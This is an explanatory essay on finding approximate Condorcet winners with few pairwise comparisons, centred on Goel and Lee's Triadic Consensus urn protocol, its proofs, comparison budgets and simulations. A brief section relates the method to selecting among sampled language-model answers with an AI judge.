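# Choosing a top response with few pairwise comparisons: approximate Condorcet winners when the raters are also candidates

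## Condorcet winners, medians and the cost of comparing many candidates

Social choice theory studies how to turn the preferences of a group's members into one decision. Most voting rules assume a list of candidates short enough for every voter to read. In online consultations, voters can also write the proposals, so the list can grow too long for that. Goel and Lee (2012), in *Triadic Consensus*, imagine a city government that asks its residents for a budget that would halve the deficit and receives ten thousand proposals, one from each participant. A resident might read only five of them, but the city wants a single proposal that it can defend as the choice of the whole group. To judge a method for finding that proposal, we need to define the right winner and measure the work required to find it.

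### Majority votes between two proposals

In a pairwise comparison, a voter says which of two candidates they prefer. If all voters compare the same two candidates, the one with more votes wins the match. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that would beat every other candidate in such a match. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, argued that a voting rule should elect this candidate whenever one exists.

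The Condorcet winner need not be the candidate with the most first places. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. A has the most first places, with eight, but the other 13 voters put A last. Only six voters put C first, yet C beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda would have elected B, who gets more votes than C across all the matches (44 against 38). Voting theorists still argue about which rule is better, and Goel and Lee aim for Condorcet's winner.

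Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose a town must choose between a park, a library and a pool. Anna ranks them park, library, pool. Ben ranks them library, pool, park, and Carla ranks them pool, park, library. Anna and Carla prefer the park to the library, Anna and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Carla prefer the pool to the park. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. If the town votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) reports that studies of real elections suggest such cycles are rare, but majority voting does not rule them out.

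### Preferences that fit a line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black identified a condition that does rule them out. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they lie in either direction from the voter's favourite point. Tax rates are the standard example. A politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20% might rank 25% or 15% second, but would be unlikely to rank 70% second and 40% third.

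Suppose five residents each propose a sum for a new park: 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 thousand dollars. The middle proposal is 40. Against any smaller proposal, the residents at 40, 70 and 90 vote for 40, because the smaller sum is further below their own proposals. Against any larger proposal, the residents at 10, 20 and 40 vote for 40 for the same reason in reverse. The median voter's proposal therefore gets three of the five votes in every comparison, which makes it the Condorcet winner. The argument works for any odd number of voters. With an even number, such as 10,000, the two middle proposals tie and no proposal beats either of them.

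Placing the proposals on a line also rules out cycles among the lower-ranked ones. Of any three proposals on a line, no voter can rank the middle one last, because one of the outer two always lies beyond it from the voter's position. In the town's cycle, Anna ranks the pool last, Ben the park and Carla the library, so no arrangement on a line can produce all three rankings.

Francis Galton noticed the majority property of the median in 1907, after collecting guesses of an ox's weight at a fair. Goel and Lee, in *Large-Scale Decision-Making via Small Group Interactions*, quote his remark that every estimate but the middle one is "condemned as too low or too high by a majority of the voters". Galton also preferred the median to the mean because one wild guess has little effect on the median.

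### Distances in place of a line

Budgets differ in more than one respect, so a line may be too simple to represent them. A metric space is more general. It is a set of points with a distance between any two of them. The distance is zero only from a point to itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Each voter and each candidate is assigned a point, and each voter ranks the candidates from nearest to farthest. When people vote on each other's proposals, one point represents both the person and their proposal. The rankings come from the distances, but the organiser never sees the distances, so a voting procedure can use only the votes.

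On a line, ranking by distance always gives single-peaked preferences, and it also determines the order of some pairs that single-peakedness leaves open. Single-peakedness allows the resident at 40 to rank either 20 or 70 second, but ranking by distance puts 20 second because it is 20 away and 70 is 30 away.

The guarantee fails in a plane, even with only three voters. Suppose the park, the library and the pool are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, in anticlockwise order, and one voter stands near each corner, slightly anticlockwise of it. Anna is nearest the park, then the library, then the pool. Ben's and Carla's rankings follow the same pattern, which produces the cycle again.

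For such spaces, theorists often replace the middle rank with the generalized median, the point with the smallest total distance to all participants. On a line, this is the ordinary median. A related measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio between the total distance from voters to the chosen candidate and the smallest possible total.

### Two meanings of "approximate"

Most organisers don't need to find the exact Condorcet winner among 10,000 proposals. An approximate Condorcet winner falls short of an exact one by a stated amount, which researchers express in two ways.

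One measure is rank distance from the median, with the proposals numbered from one end of the line to the other. A winner at rank 4,950 out of 10,000 misses the middle by about 50 places, and Goel and Lee describe any winner between ranks 4,950 and 5,050 as belonging to the top 1 percent, meaning the most central 1 percent. The city wants a central proposal on the deficit question because a majority will back the middle one against any rival. Rank distance doesn't measure whether the budget is well drafted or adds up.

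The other measure is vote share against rivals. *Crowdsourcing for Participatory Democracies* (Lee, Goel and colleagues, 2014) defines an ε-Condorcet winner, for n participants and m ideas, as an idea that receives at least (1 − ε)n/2 votes against at least (1 − ε)(m − 1) of the others. With 1,000 participants, 100 ideas and ε = 0.05, the idea needs at least 475 votes against at least 95 of its 99 rivals. Lee, Goel and colleagues interpret this to mean that changing at most a fraction ε of the comparisons involving such an idea could make it an exact winner.

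The definition is lenient in two ways. An idea can lose all 99 matches by 475 to 525 and still qualify. It can also qualify by winning 95 matches and losing the other four badly. The number of bad losses allowed grows with the number of candidates. With the same ε, as many as 499 of 10,000 candidates could beat the chosen one by any margin. This matters a great deal if those 499 are the only good candidates, but hardly at all if they are near-copies of the chosen one.

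On a line, a small rank error guarantees a decent vote share. The proposal at rank 4,950 gets the votes of everyone from rank 1 to 4,950 against any rival to its right, and a majority against any rival to its left, so its share never falls below 49.5%. When proposals don't lie on a line, rank distance has no meaning, but we can still count vote share. This works even for a cycle. Each option in the town's three-way cycle qualifies as an approximate Condorcet winner only when ε is at least 1/3.

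### What full rankings and the median rule would cost

The direct way to find a Condorcet winner is to collect a complete ranking from every voter and compute the result of every match from those rankings. A computer can easily tally the almost 50 million matches among 10,000 proposals, but ranking the proposals takes voters too long. A person who sorts m items by pairwise comparisons needs on the order of m log m of them. For 10,000 items, any sorting method needs at least about 118,000 comparisons in the worst case. At ten seconds each, these would take every participant eight weeks of full-time work.

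Goel and Lee cite a result by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that, for many common voting rules, voters must in the worst case supply essentially as much information as their entire ranking, however cleverly the questions are chosen. Voters need fewer comparisons when the proposals lie along a known line, because each voter's least favourite must then be at one of the two ends. The voter compares the two ends, ranks the loser last and repeats with the remaining proposals. Elkind and colleagues explain that ranking m proposals this way takes m − 1 comparisons, which is still 9,999 per person for 10,000 proposals.

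On a line, the median voting rule picks a winner with far less work. Each voter names a favourite point, and the organiser returns the median of those points. In the city's case, everyone's favourite is their own proposal, so the organiser needs only one position per person. The rule also gives nobody a reason to lie. If a voter to the left of the median reports a point further left, the result doesn't change, and if they report a point to the right of the median, the result can only move away from their favourite. With averaging, a voter can pull the result towards their favourite by exaggerating.

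The catch is that somebody has to know the line. Goel and Lee give three reasons why this defeats the rule in practice:

- The organiser needs the order of the proposals along the axis to find the middle one.
- Voters need to know the axis too. It may be a weighted mix of several criteria, in which case preferences could be single-peaked without anyone being able to name the dimension.
- Even a familiar axis may have no usable scale. People understand what "liberal" and "conservative" mean, but nobody can usefully report being seventy percent liberal.

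Fast algorithms can recover a hidden axis from voters' rankings, but collecting those rankings takes too much effort. In Goel and Lee's protocol, Triadic Consensus, random groups of three repeatedly vote among themselves. The protocol requires such an axis to exist, but nobody needs to know where it is.

### From submitted proposals to sampled answers

Language models now produce candidate lists of the same length. In best-of-N selection, a system samples N answers to one prompt from a model and returns the one that a selection procedure picks. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution, but the procedure may still fail to select it, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system that sampled 5,000 programs for each subtask of an international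 programming olympiad and reached a gold-medal score. The system scored higher without the contest's limit on submissions, and better selection could narrow that gap. The rater in such systems is often an AI judge, a language model asked to say which of two answers is better.

Condorcet's definition carries over easily to preference learning. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines the Condorcet winner as the answer that has a better than even chance of being preferred in every pairing. Goel and Lee's result may not carry over, because they proved it for people who are both voters and candidates and whose opinions lie on a line. A sampled answer casts no vote, and it is far from obvious that a judge's preferences among 5,000 programs follow any line. Whether the budget is still small depends greatly on what one counts.

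A comparison budget is the number of pairwise judgments used, either per rater or in total. The small budgets in this literature are averages per rater.

| Setting | Candidates | Raters | Average per rater | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and Lee, from the proved bound | 10,000 | 10,000 | 177 | 1,770,000 |
| Goel and Lee, conjectured | 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 | 133,000 |
| Lee and colleagues, error 0.05 | 100 | 1,000 | 18.6 | about 18,600 |
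| Lee and colleagues, error 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 8.2 | about 8,200 |

The first two rows are rough. They give the base-2 logarithm of 10,000 (13.3) and the square of that logarithm (177), leaving out any constant factors in the real process. The last two rows extrapolate a trend from a Finnish consultation with at most 15 ideas per topic, and their error figure is for Borda scores, not head-to-head wins. Goel and Lee also concede that some participants may face many more comparisons than the average, which could put people off in a large online vote.

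For a city, the per-rater column matters, because each resident has limited patience and every new proposal brings a new voter. Sampling another answer from a model doesn't add a rater. If one AI judge makes every comparison, the relevant number is the total, which is 133,000 judgments by the conjectured figure and 1.77 million by the proved one. Spreading the calls over a thousand copies of the judge shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of judgments. Work on sampled answers already counts total calls. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), for instance, counts M × N model calls for scoring N candidates M times each. By that count, Triadic Consensus no longer looks efficient. A knockout tournament, in which the loser of each match drops out, needs 9,999 matches for 10,000 candidates, so 133,000 judgments would be enough for thirteen votes on every match.

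## How votes among three find a near-median candidate on a line

The totals of 133,000 and 1.77 million comparisons for ten thousand proposals both come from Goel and Lee's analysis of an urn of balls. On a website the urn would be a list of names in a database. Goel and Lee model it as an urn so that they can colour the balls and use known results about how colours spread.

### The protocol

The urn starts with k balls for each of the n participants, and each ball carries its participant's name. The organiser then repeats three steps:

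1. Draw three balls at random with replacement, which means that the same ball can come up more than once.
2. If the three names differ, ask each of the three people to vote between the other two people's proposals. Whoever gets two votes wins. If a name comes up two or three times, that person wins without a vote.
3. Write the winner's name on every ball drawn.

The process stops when all the balls carry the same name, and that person's proposal is the group's choice. Nobody votes on their own proposal or has to look at more than two proposals at a time, and the organiser never learns where anyone stands on the line. Once a person's name is gone from the urn, their proposal can't win and the organiser won't call on them again. A larger k makes the result more accurate but requires more votes.

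The three votes in step 2 can't split one each if people vote honestly for the nearer proposal. Suppose Anna votes for Ben, Ben for Carla and Carla for Anna. Then Anna is closer to Ben than to Carla, Carla is closer to Anna than to Ben, and Ben is closer to Carla than to Anna. Together, these would make the distance from Anna to Ben smaller than itself, which is impossible. Goel and Lee include rules for such ties to deter strategic voting.

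Take the five residents from the park example, who proposed 10, 20, 40, 70 and 90 thousand dollars, and give each of them one ball. One possible run goes like this:

| Round | Balls drawn | Votes | Winner | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 90 | 10 and 90 vote for 20; 20 votes for 10 | 20 | 20, 20, 20, 40, 70 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 70 | 20 and 70 vote for 40; 40 votes for 20 | 40 | 20, 20, 40, 40, 40 |
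| 3 | 20, 40, 40 | none | 40 | 20, 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| 4 | 40, 40, 40 | none | 40 | 20, 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| 5 | 20, 40, 40 | none | 40 | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 |

The median proposal wins after six comparisons, two of them by the resident at 20 and one by each of the others. The resident at 20 held three of the five balls after the first round but lost. The median could have lost with different draws. For example, if the first draw had been 20, 70 and 90, the resident at 70 would have taken three balls and become the favourite.

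### Why the winner lands near the middle

On a line, the middle member of any triad wins. Each outer member chooses between the middle proposal and one that lies beyond it, so both vote for the middle one. Those two votes are a majority, so the middle member's own vote can't change the result.

A person who wins one triad may lose the next, so Goel and Lee follow the whole urn. They number the participants from 1 to n along the line and cut it after some participant i. They colour the balls of participants 1 to i red and the others blue, then ignore the names. If a draw contains two red balls and one blue, the middle ball must be red, so the blue ball turns red. If it contains two blue and one red, the red ball turns blue. Three balls of one colour may exchange names but keep their colour.

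So the colours follow a simple rule in which the majority in each draw converts the minority. If a fraction p of the balls is red, the chances in each round are:

- 3p²(1 − p) that one blue ball turns red
- 3p(1 − p)² that one red ball turns blue
- the remainder that no colour changes

Goel and Lee call the second expression the urn function. With 60% red balls, red gains a ball with probability 0.432 and loses one with probability 0.288. The larger colour tends to grow, and its odds in each exchange improve as its lead widens.

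Goel and Lee take the probability that red wins from a general theorem on urns by Lee and Bruck, but for this particular urn a short argument is enough. Start with one ball per participant and let h(R) be the probability that an urn with R red balls ends up entirely red. Clearly h(0) = 0 and h(n) = 1. In between, the next change of colour takes the urn to either R + 1 or R − 1 red balls, so h(R) is an average of its two neighbours, weighted by the chances of going up and down. Rearranging gives

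h(R + 1) − h(R) = [(n − R)/R] × [h(R) − h(R − 1)].

Each increase in h is the previous increase multiplied by (n − R)/R. If the first one is s, the next is s(n − 1), the one after that is s(n − 1)(n − 2)/2, and so on. These are s times the numbers in the row of Pascal's triangle that adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. The increases must add up to 1, so s is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

Now compare two neighbouring cuts. Participant i wins exactly when the winner is among the first i participants but not among the first i − 1. The probability of that is h(i) − h(i − 1), which gives

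Pr[winner = i] = C(n − 1, i − 1)/2ⁿ⁻¹,

where C(n − 1, i − 1) is the number of ways to choose i − 1 things from n − 1. This is the distribution of heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the five residents, the chances from left to right are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The median wins only three times in eight, but the winner is at most one place away from it in seven runs out of eight.

The coin tosses can be pictured as those of an organiser who sees the line and repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the leftmost or the rightmost remaining participant. After n − 1 tosses one person is left, and it is participant i if exactly i − 1 tosses removed someone from the left. Goel and Lee point out that this procedure picks a winner with exactly the same probabilities as the triads do. The triads don't require anyone to know which participants are extreme.

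The derivation uses only the order of the proposals, so it holds for all single-peaked preferences, not just those based on distance. But it requires the middle member to win every time, so it assumes there are no voting errors.

### How many comparisons the proof allows

Each round takes at most three comparisons. Goel and Lee again begin with a single cut to count the rounds. For any starting mix of colours, the expected number of rounds until only one colour is left is at most n ln n + O(n), where ln is the natural logarithm and O(n) is a term that grows no faster than n.

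Two slow stretches produce the logarithm. When the colours are almost balanced, neither has much of an advantage, and the urn can stay near an even split. Near the end, the last balls of the losing colour are rarely drawn. A single blue ball among 10,000 has only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of being drawn in a given round, so it remains for more than 3,000 rounds on average.

One cut only determines which side the winner is on. So Goel and Lee put the first cut in the middle, wait until only one half of the participants have balls left, put a new cut in the middle of that half, and repeat. After log₂ n halvings, one name remains. With at most three comparisons per round, this takes about 3 × n ln n × log₂ n comparisons, or O(n log² n) in total and O(log² n) per person. With k balls each, the urn behaves as if it had kn participants, so the total is O(kn log²(kn)).

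This bound is generous because the proof assumes that, after each halving, the surviving balls are spread evenly over the remaining participants. By then, the balls have actually gathered towards the middle, since the early rounds affect every cut at once. For this reason, and because simulations also suggested it, Goel and Lee conjecture that the true total is only O(kn log(kn)).

A rough calculation makes the conjecture plausible. When a ball belonging to a participant close to the median is drawn, the other two balls lie on opposite sides of it about half the time. The participant then gains two balls, and otherwise loses one, for an average gain of half a ball per draw. Each ball is drawn about three times over n rounds, so the participant's holding grows at a rate of about 1.5 per n rounds, compounding continuously. Growing from one ball to 10,000 therefore takes about ln(10,000)/1.5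 ≈ 6 times n rounds, or about 18 comparisons per person. The result contains a single logarithm, as the conjecture does, but the calculation is not a proof because it ignores luck and the slow final rounds (which need few votes).

Nobody seems to have published a proof since. Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, showed that the bound holds with high probability, not just on average, but they kept the second logarithm. They consider all the cuts together because the vote ends only when every cut has settled. The probability that a cut is still open after e times its expected-time bound is at most 1/e, and the same limit applies to each further period of that length if the cut is still open. After on the order of ln n periods, the chance that a given cut is still open is small even when summed over all the cuts. Each period has length on the order of n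 ln n, so needing ln n of them adds the second logarithm. Showing that a single cut almost never needs more than a constant multiple of n log n rounds would remove that logarithm and settle the conjecture.

Computer scientists have a bound of this kind for a process closely related to the urn. *Stabilizing Consensus with Many Opinions* (2015) describes a network in which every node takes a random sample of values and adopts the median of its sample. With only two values, the median of three is the majority value, as with red and blue balls. In *Stabilizing Consensus with the Power of Two Choices* (2011), Doerr, Goldberg and colleagues found that their version reaches consensus in O(log n) time with high probability if nobody tampers with the values. If n nodes each update once per time step, that is on the order of n log n updates, as in the conjecture. This makes the conjecture more plausible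 but doesn't prove it, because the nodes update simultaneously and each changes only its own value, whereas the triads meet one at a time and relabel every ball drawn.

### Ten thousand participants

For the city's 10,000 proposals with one ball each, the winner's rank is one plus the number of heads in 9,999 coin tosses. Its standard deviation is ½√9,999, or about 50 places. About 95% of winners therefore rank between 4,900 and 5,100, within 100 places of the median, but each of the two middle proposals wins less than 1% of the time.

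Missing the median by 100 places makes little difference in a head-to-head vote. The proposal at rank 4,900 gets at least 49% against any rival, just as the one at rank 4,950 gets at least 49.5%.

The introduction to Goel and Lee's 2012 paper gives a range half as wide. It puts the winner between 4,950 and 5,050 with 95% probability, and between 4,900 and 5,100 with 99.99% probability. These figures are wrong for one ball each, since by the paper's own theorem only about 69% of winners fall in the narrower range. Both percentages are correct for four balls each, because quadrupling the balls halves the standard deviation to 25 places. Goel and Lee's February 2012 draft gives a range of 468 to 532 for 1,000 participants, which does agree with the theorem for one ball each.

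The slip matters for the budget, because the 177 comparisons per person in the same passage belong to one ball. The more accurate version costs about five times as much:

| Balls per person | Range of 95% of winners | Comparisons per person, log² formula | Comparisons per person, conjectured formula | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,900 to 5,100 | 177 | 13.3 | 1.77 million, or 133,000 if the conjecture holds |
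| 4 | 4,950 to 5,050 | 935 | 61 | 9.35 million, or 612,000 if the conjecture holds |

These figures all leave out constant factors, so they aren't upper limits. With its constants included, the halving argument gives 3 × 9.2 × 13.3, or about 367 comparisons per person with one ball each, not counting smaller terms. The true number is probably far lower, because many late rounds need no vote. If the rough growth calculation is about right, a real vote would take perhaps 15 to 20 comparisons per person, which is slightly more than the conjectured formula gives and a small fraction of the proof's bound.

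The comparisons are also spread unevenly, which the average does not show. Suppose ten names are left with 1,000 balls each. Before one of the ten can win, the other 9,000 balls must be relabelled, and a round relabels at most two, so at least 4,500 more rounds must follow. Any votes in those rounds fall on the same ten people, who would each face hundreds of comparisons. But each of them can be asked only 36 different questions, or 360 in total, so most of those votes would be repeats. The published protocol does not store answers, but if an organiser did, no finalist would have to judge the same pair twice.

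### When an error of √n places is tolerable

In general, with n participants, the winner is about ½√n places from the median. This distance grows with n but shrinks as a fraction of n. Goel and Lee argue that there is often little point in reducing this distance further, because the participants are themselves a sample.

Suppose 10,000 of the city's million residents, drawn at random, take part. Each is equally likely to stand to the left or right of the whole city's median, so the number on the left varies like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 50. The exact median of the participants would therefore typically miss the city's median by about 50 places. The protocol's error is independent of this sampling error, and together they have a standard deviation of about 71 places. As a share of the city's population, an exact method would typically be off by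 0.5 percentage points and the triads by 0.7, a difference few organisers would spend much to remove.

The argument depends on how representative the sample is, though. People who volunteer for a consultation on the deficit may lean to one side of the issue, and that bias could easily exceed 0.7 percentage points. Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't reduce it. If the 10,000 participants are the entire electorate, there is no sampling error to compare with, so an organiser who wants a smaller error has to use more balls.

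Sampling can also make the total number of comparisons independent of the size of the crowd. If the winner only needs to be within a share ε of the median, measured in ranks, the organiser can sample on the order of 1/ε² participants and run the protocol among them alone. The proved bound then gives a total on the order of (1/ε²) log²(1/ε²) comparisons. With a random sample of 10,000 people, 95% of winners fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the population median, whether the population is one million or a hundred million. Halving this error requires a sample four times as large.

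If all one million residents took part instead, the error would fall to a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. The conjectured number of comparisons per person would rise only from 13.3 to about 20, but the total would rise from 133,000 to about 20 million. Inviting everyone is therefore better if only the number of comparisons per rater matters, but a sample is better if the total matters.

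The winner has to come from the sample. This is harmless on a line, because a random sample of 10,000 contains plenty of proposals near the middle. But if proposals also differ in quality, the sample may not include the best one.

### Why not two candidates and one voter?

A simpler rule than voting in triads is what Goel and Lee call Hot-or-Not Consensus. It draws two balls as candidates and a third as the voter. The voter picks one of the two, and both candidate balls take the winner's name.

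To compare the rules, Goel and Lee spread the participants evenly over a line from 0 to 1 and calculate where the first-round winner is likely to be. For a triad, the probability density at point x is 6x(1 − x). A proposal at x wins if one of the other two members is to its left and the other is to its right, which has probability 2x(1 − x), and this is multiplied by three because any of the three members could be the one at x. For Hot-or-Not, the density is 3x(1 − x) + ½, halfway between the triad's density and the flat density of a winner picked at random.

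The difference is greatest at the ends. The outermost tenth of the line, 5% at each end, supplies 1.5% of triad winners and 5.7% of Hot-or-Not winners, compared with 10% of random picks. In a Hot-or-Not match between proposals at 0.02 and 0.5, the proposal at 0.02 wins whenever the voter is left of 0.26, about a quarter of the time. In a triad, it needs two votes, which it can get only if another member is even more extreme.

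Goel and Lee warn that this describes a single round and not the final accuracy of the two rules. The comparison also favours triads because a triad uses three votes and a Hot-or-Not round uses only one. For evenly spread participants and any cut, the average movement of balls towards the larger side in the first round is c(1 − c)(2c − 1) for Hot-or-Not, where c is the share of balls to the left of the cut, and three times that for a triad. Both rules therefore pull towards the middle equally strongly per vote, but random movement across the cut has twice the variance per vote under Hot-or-Not. By this measure, triads are better because their movement is less random, but their advantage is smaller than the densities suggest.

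The proof for triads also fails for Hot-or-Not. If the cut falls between the residents at 70 and 90, then 90 is blue and everyone else is red. When the candidates are 10 and 90, the red voter at 70 picks the blue candidate, who is only 20 away. The colours alone don't determine the odds, so the coin-toss formula doesn't apply.

Dropping the third person altogether does more harm. In their 2016 paper, Goel and Lee consider protocols in which people meet in pairs and each pair settles on a position between its two members. The only other condition is that the outcome depends only on how the two opinions relate to each other. On a line, swapping the two members gives a mirror image of the same situation, so the average outcome of a meeting must be the midpoint. Meetings therefore don't change the group's expected average opinion, and no choice of who meets whom can move the group from its average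 to its median.

This works poorly when the median and the average are far apart. Suppose 1,001 people want to spend nothing on the park and another 1,000 want to spend $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 and so on up to $1 million. The median is zero, which a majority already favours, while the average is about $250,000. Whatever the sequence of meetings, the final choice's expected total distance from the participants is at least about one-eighth above the minimum, and adding more people in the same pattern doesn't reduce this lower bound. Goel and Lee remarked of this kind of example in 2014 that the meetings destroy a consensus that existed at the start. In a triad with two members at zero, those two outvote the third.

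## Proofs and simulations for opinions that do not lie on a line

When opinions lie on a line, the middle member of every triad wins. Three points in a plane may not have a middle one, but the vote still has a predictable winner. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla form a triad, and each votes for the nearer of the other two. If Anna and Carla are the farthest apart, both are nearer to Ben than to each other, so both vote for him and he wins.

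1. Anna votes for Ben, who is closer to her than Carla is.
2. Carla votes for Ben, who is closer to her than Anna is.
3. Ben has two votes and wins, whichever way he votes himself.

The winner is always the person opposite the longest side of the triangle, which again rules out a three-way tie among honest voters. The argument requires distances to be the same in both directions, but it doesn't use the triangle inequality. The winner is also the most central of the three, with the smallest total distance to the other two, because each member's total is the perimeter minus the opposite side.

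A single round therefore works as well in a plane as on a line. The difficulty comes with many successive rounds. Goel and Lee give the example of people who choose an ice-cream flavour by its sweetness and fattiness. Suppose Anna wants sweetness 1 and fattiness 5, Ben wants 3 and 2, and Carla wants 6 and 4. If the distance between two flavours is the difference in sweetness plus the difference in fattiness, Anna and Carla are 6 apart and Ben is 5 from each of them, so Ben wins.

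If we colour a ball red when its fattiness is above 3 and blue otherwise, Anna and Carla are red and Ben is blue, so one blue ball has just turned two red balls blue. The urn proof depends on the opposite: on a line, a minority ball in a draw always takes the majority colour. In two dimensions the result also depends on people's positions within each colour, so the coin-toss formula no longer applies.

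### Simulations on a grid and a circle

In 2012 Goel and Lee left the analysis of opinions that do not lie on a line open and simulated two arrangements in the plane. In one, a voter stands at every point of a square grid, and the Condorcet winner is at the centre. In the other, voters stand evenly around a circle, with one more at its centre. The central voter is the Condorcet winner because two-thirds of the voters on the circle are closer to the centre than to any given rival on the circle.

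| Voters | Grid: standard deviation of winner's position | Grid: votes per voter | Circle: runs won by the centre | Circle: votes per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.95 cells | 2.0 | 36.8% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.16 cells | 3.4 | 33.8% | 4.2 |
| 400 | 1.24 cells | 4.6 | 30.5% | 6.6 |
| 6,400 | 1.56 cells | 7.3 | 30.2% | 11.8 |

On the largest grid, 80 by 80, the voters cast about 47,000 votes. Each time the number of voters quadrupled, the number of votes per voter rose by about 1.3, as it would if it grew logarithmically. Voters also needed fewer comparisons than the 15 to 20 per person estimated for 10,000 people on a line. This may be because central labels multiply faster on a disc. By a rough calculation, a person at the centre of an evenly filled disc wins about 61% of their triads, compared with half on a line.

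The winner's typical error was about 2% of the grid's width. No rival could get more than about 53% of the votes against a winner 1.6 cells from the centre, so these winners are good approximations by vote share too. But the grid results come from only 100 runs per size, and the simulated voters made no errors.

Goel and Lee designed the circle to be a harder case. The central voter wins two-thirds of her triads with two people from the circle, but she starts with only one ball. She loses it in her first such triad a third of the time, and further losses while she holds only a few balls raise her chance of being eliminated early to about 37%. Her other defeats come later, because the remaining balls on the circle can gather on one side. Once they all lie within 60 degrees of each other, any two of them are closer to each other than to the centre, so she loses every triad with two of them.

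Goel and Lee suggest repeating the whole process and choosing the most frequent winner. If the central voter wins 30% of runs, they would have about a 99% chance of winning at least two of 20, while any one person on the circle would hardly ever win twice. With 6,400 voters, the 20 runs would take about 235 votes from each voter.

How much a failed run matters depends on the measure. A winner on the circle has a total distance about 27% above the minimum and loses to the centre by two to one. But it roughly ties with everyone else on the circle, so it is still an approximate Condorcet winner by the vote-share definition, under which a few bad losses don't matter.

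### Median graphs

Four years later Goel and Lee made the urn argument work for a large family of spaces by giving the triad more choices. In the ice-cream example, the middle sweetness is Ben's 3 and the middle fattiness is Carla's 4. A flavour with sweetness 3 and fattiness 4 would win at least two of the triad's three votes against any other flavour. It also lies on the majority side of every cut through either scale. If the triad can give its balls to a participant who wants that flavour, the majority colour again wins at every cut.

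The general condition is that the opinions form a median graph. Each opinion is a node, and the distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In a median graph, any three nodes have exactly one node that lies on a shortest path between each pair of them. On a grid, this node combines the middle coordinates, as above. On a tree, it is the junction where the three paths meet. A graph with a triangle is not a median graph, because three nodes that are all directly linked have no such node. Goel and Lee proved that median graphs are exactly the graphs in which every three nodes have a Condorcet winner.

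Their theorem assumes that every node has at least one of the n participants, and that each triad agrees on its median and gives all three balls to a participant there. With high probability, the process ends after O(n log² n) triads. The winner's total distance to the participants is at most 1 + O(√(log n/n)) times the smallest possible total, a factor that approaches 1 as n grows.

The proof treats the graph as a collection of cuts, such as those between neighbouring columns or rows of a grid. The distance between two opinions is the number of cuts that separate them, so an opinion's total distance to the group is the sum, over all cuts, of the number of participants on the far side. Every cut behaves like the red and blue urn. The larger side almost certainly wins if the participants are split unevenly, and choosing the wrong side adds little to the total if they are split almost evenly.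 The process ends when the last cut is settled, and a median graph has few enough cuts for all of them to settle in time.

The result is stronger on some graphs. With nine participants at every point of a k-by-k grid, where k is odd, the exact centre wins with a probability above 99.4%, however large the grid is. By the coin-toss formula, the winner's rank along one scale has a standard deviation of about 1.5k places when there are 9k² participants. The middle column holds 9k participants, so it extends three standard deviations to each side of the median. The winner therefore falls in that column with a probability of 99.7%, and likewise for the middle row.

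The theorem has practical drawbacks. The triad has to find a person outside the group who holds the compromise opinion, which Goel and Lee concede takes time and would require tools for discovering other people's opinions. The O(log² n) figure per person counts meetings, each of which may involve several proposals and votes and takes more effort than a single comparison.

Second, somebody must already hold every compromise that a triad might need. With five levels on each of ten attributes, a full grid has almost 10 million points, and each would need a participant. In Goel and Lee's 2014 version, people can change their own opinions to the group's median, which removes this requirement. It also extends the result to continuous scales, where the distance between two opinions is the sum of their distances on each scale. But the final opinion may match none of the submitted proposals, so somebody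 would have to write it up.

The less demanding rule, in which a triad must choose one of its own members, has much less theory behind it. Goel and Lee proved that it works for lines and for stars, where factions sit at the ends of separate arms and a compromise group sits at the hub. A star with two arms is a line, and by the coin-toss formula, 300 people at its hub would win about 99.7% of the time against 9,700 others split evenly between the arms. With more arms, their chances are at least as good.

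For other trees and for grids, Goel and Lee had only simulations. Starting with five balls per participant, they ran the restricted rule 1,000 times on each of two graphs:

- On a binary tree of height 10, the root won 63.9% of the runs, and the root or one of its two children won 99.9%.
- On a 21-by-21 grid, the centre won 44.7%, and one of the nine central points won 99.6%.

They left a proof for all median graphs as an open problem. A city that wants to show people only pairs of proposals would have to rely on these simulations unless its residents' opinions lie on a line or a star.

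### The error that two-person meetings can't remove

Groups of two can't match these results even on a line. Goel and Lee's lower bound of one-eighth on the error of two-person meetings comes from the park example in which about half the people want to spend nothing and the rest want sums spread evenly up to $1 million. The meetings leave the expected average opinion at about $250,000. The total distance from the participants' wishes is about $500 million for spending nothing. For spending $250,000, it is about $562 million, or about one-eighth more, with $250 million of that total coming from the people who want to spend nothing.

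The ratio is 9/8. Randomness can't reduce it, because total distance is a convex function. If outcomes vary around $250,000, the worse ones add at least as much total distance as the better ones remove. With three-person groups on a median graph, by contrast, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of participants grows.

### One comparison in any metric space

Most metric spaces are neither lines nor median graphs. For an arbitrary metric space, theorists usually measure a voting procedure by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the voters' total distance from the winner to their smallest total distance from any candidate. The worst case is over all positions that fit the voters' rankings. For randomized procedures, theorists use the expected total distance from the winner.

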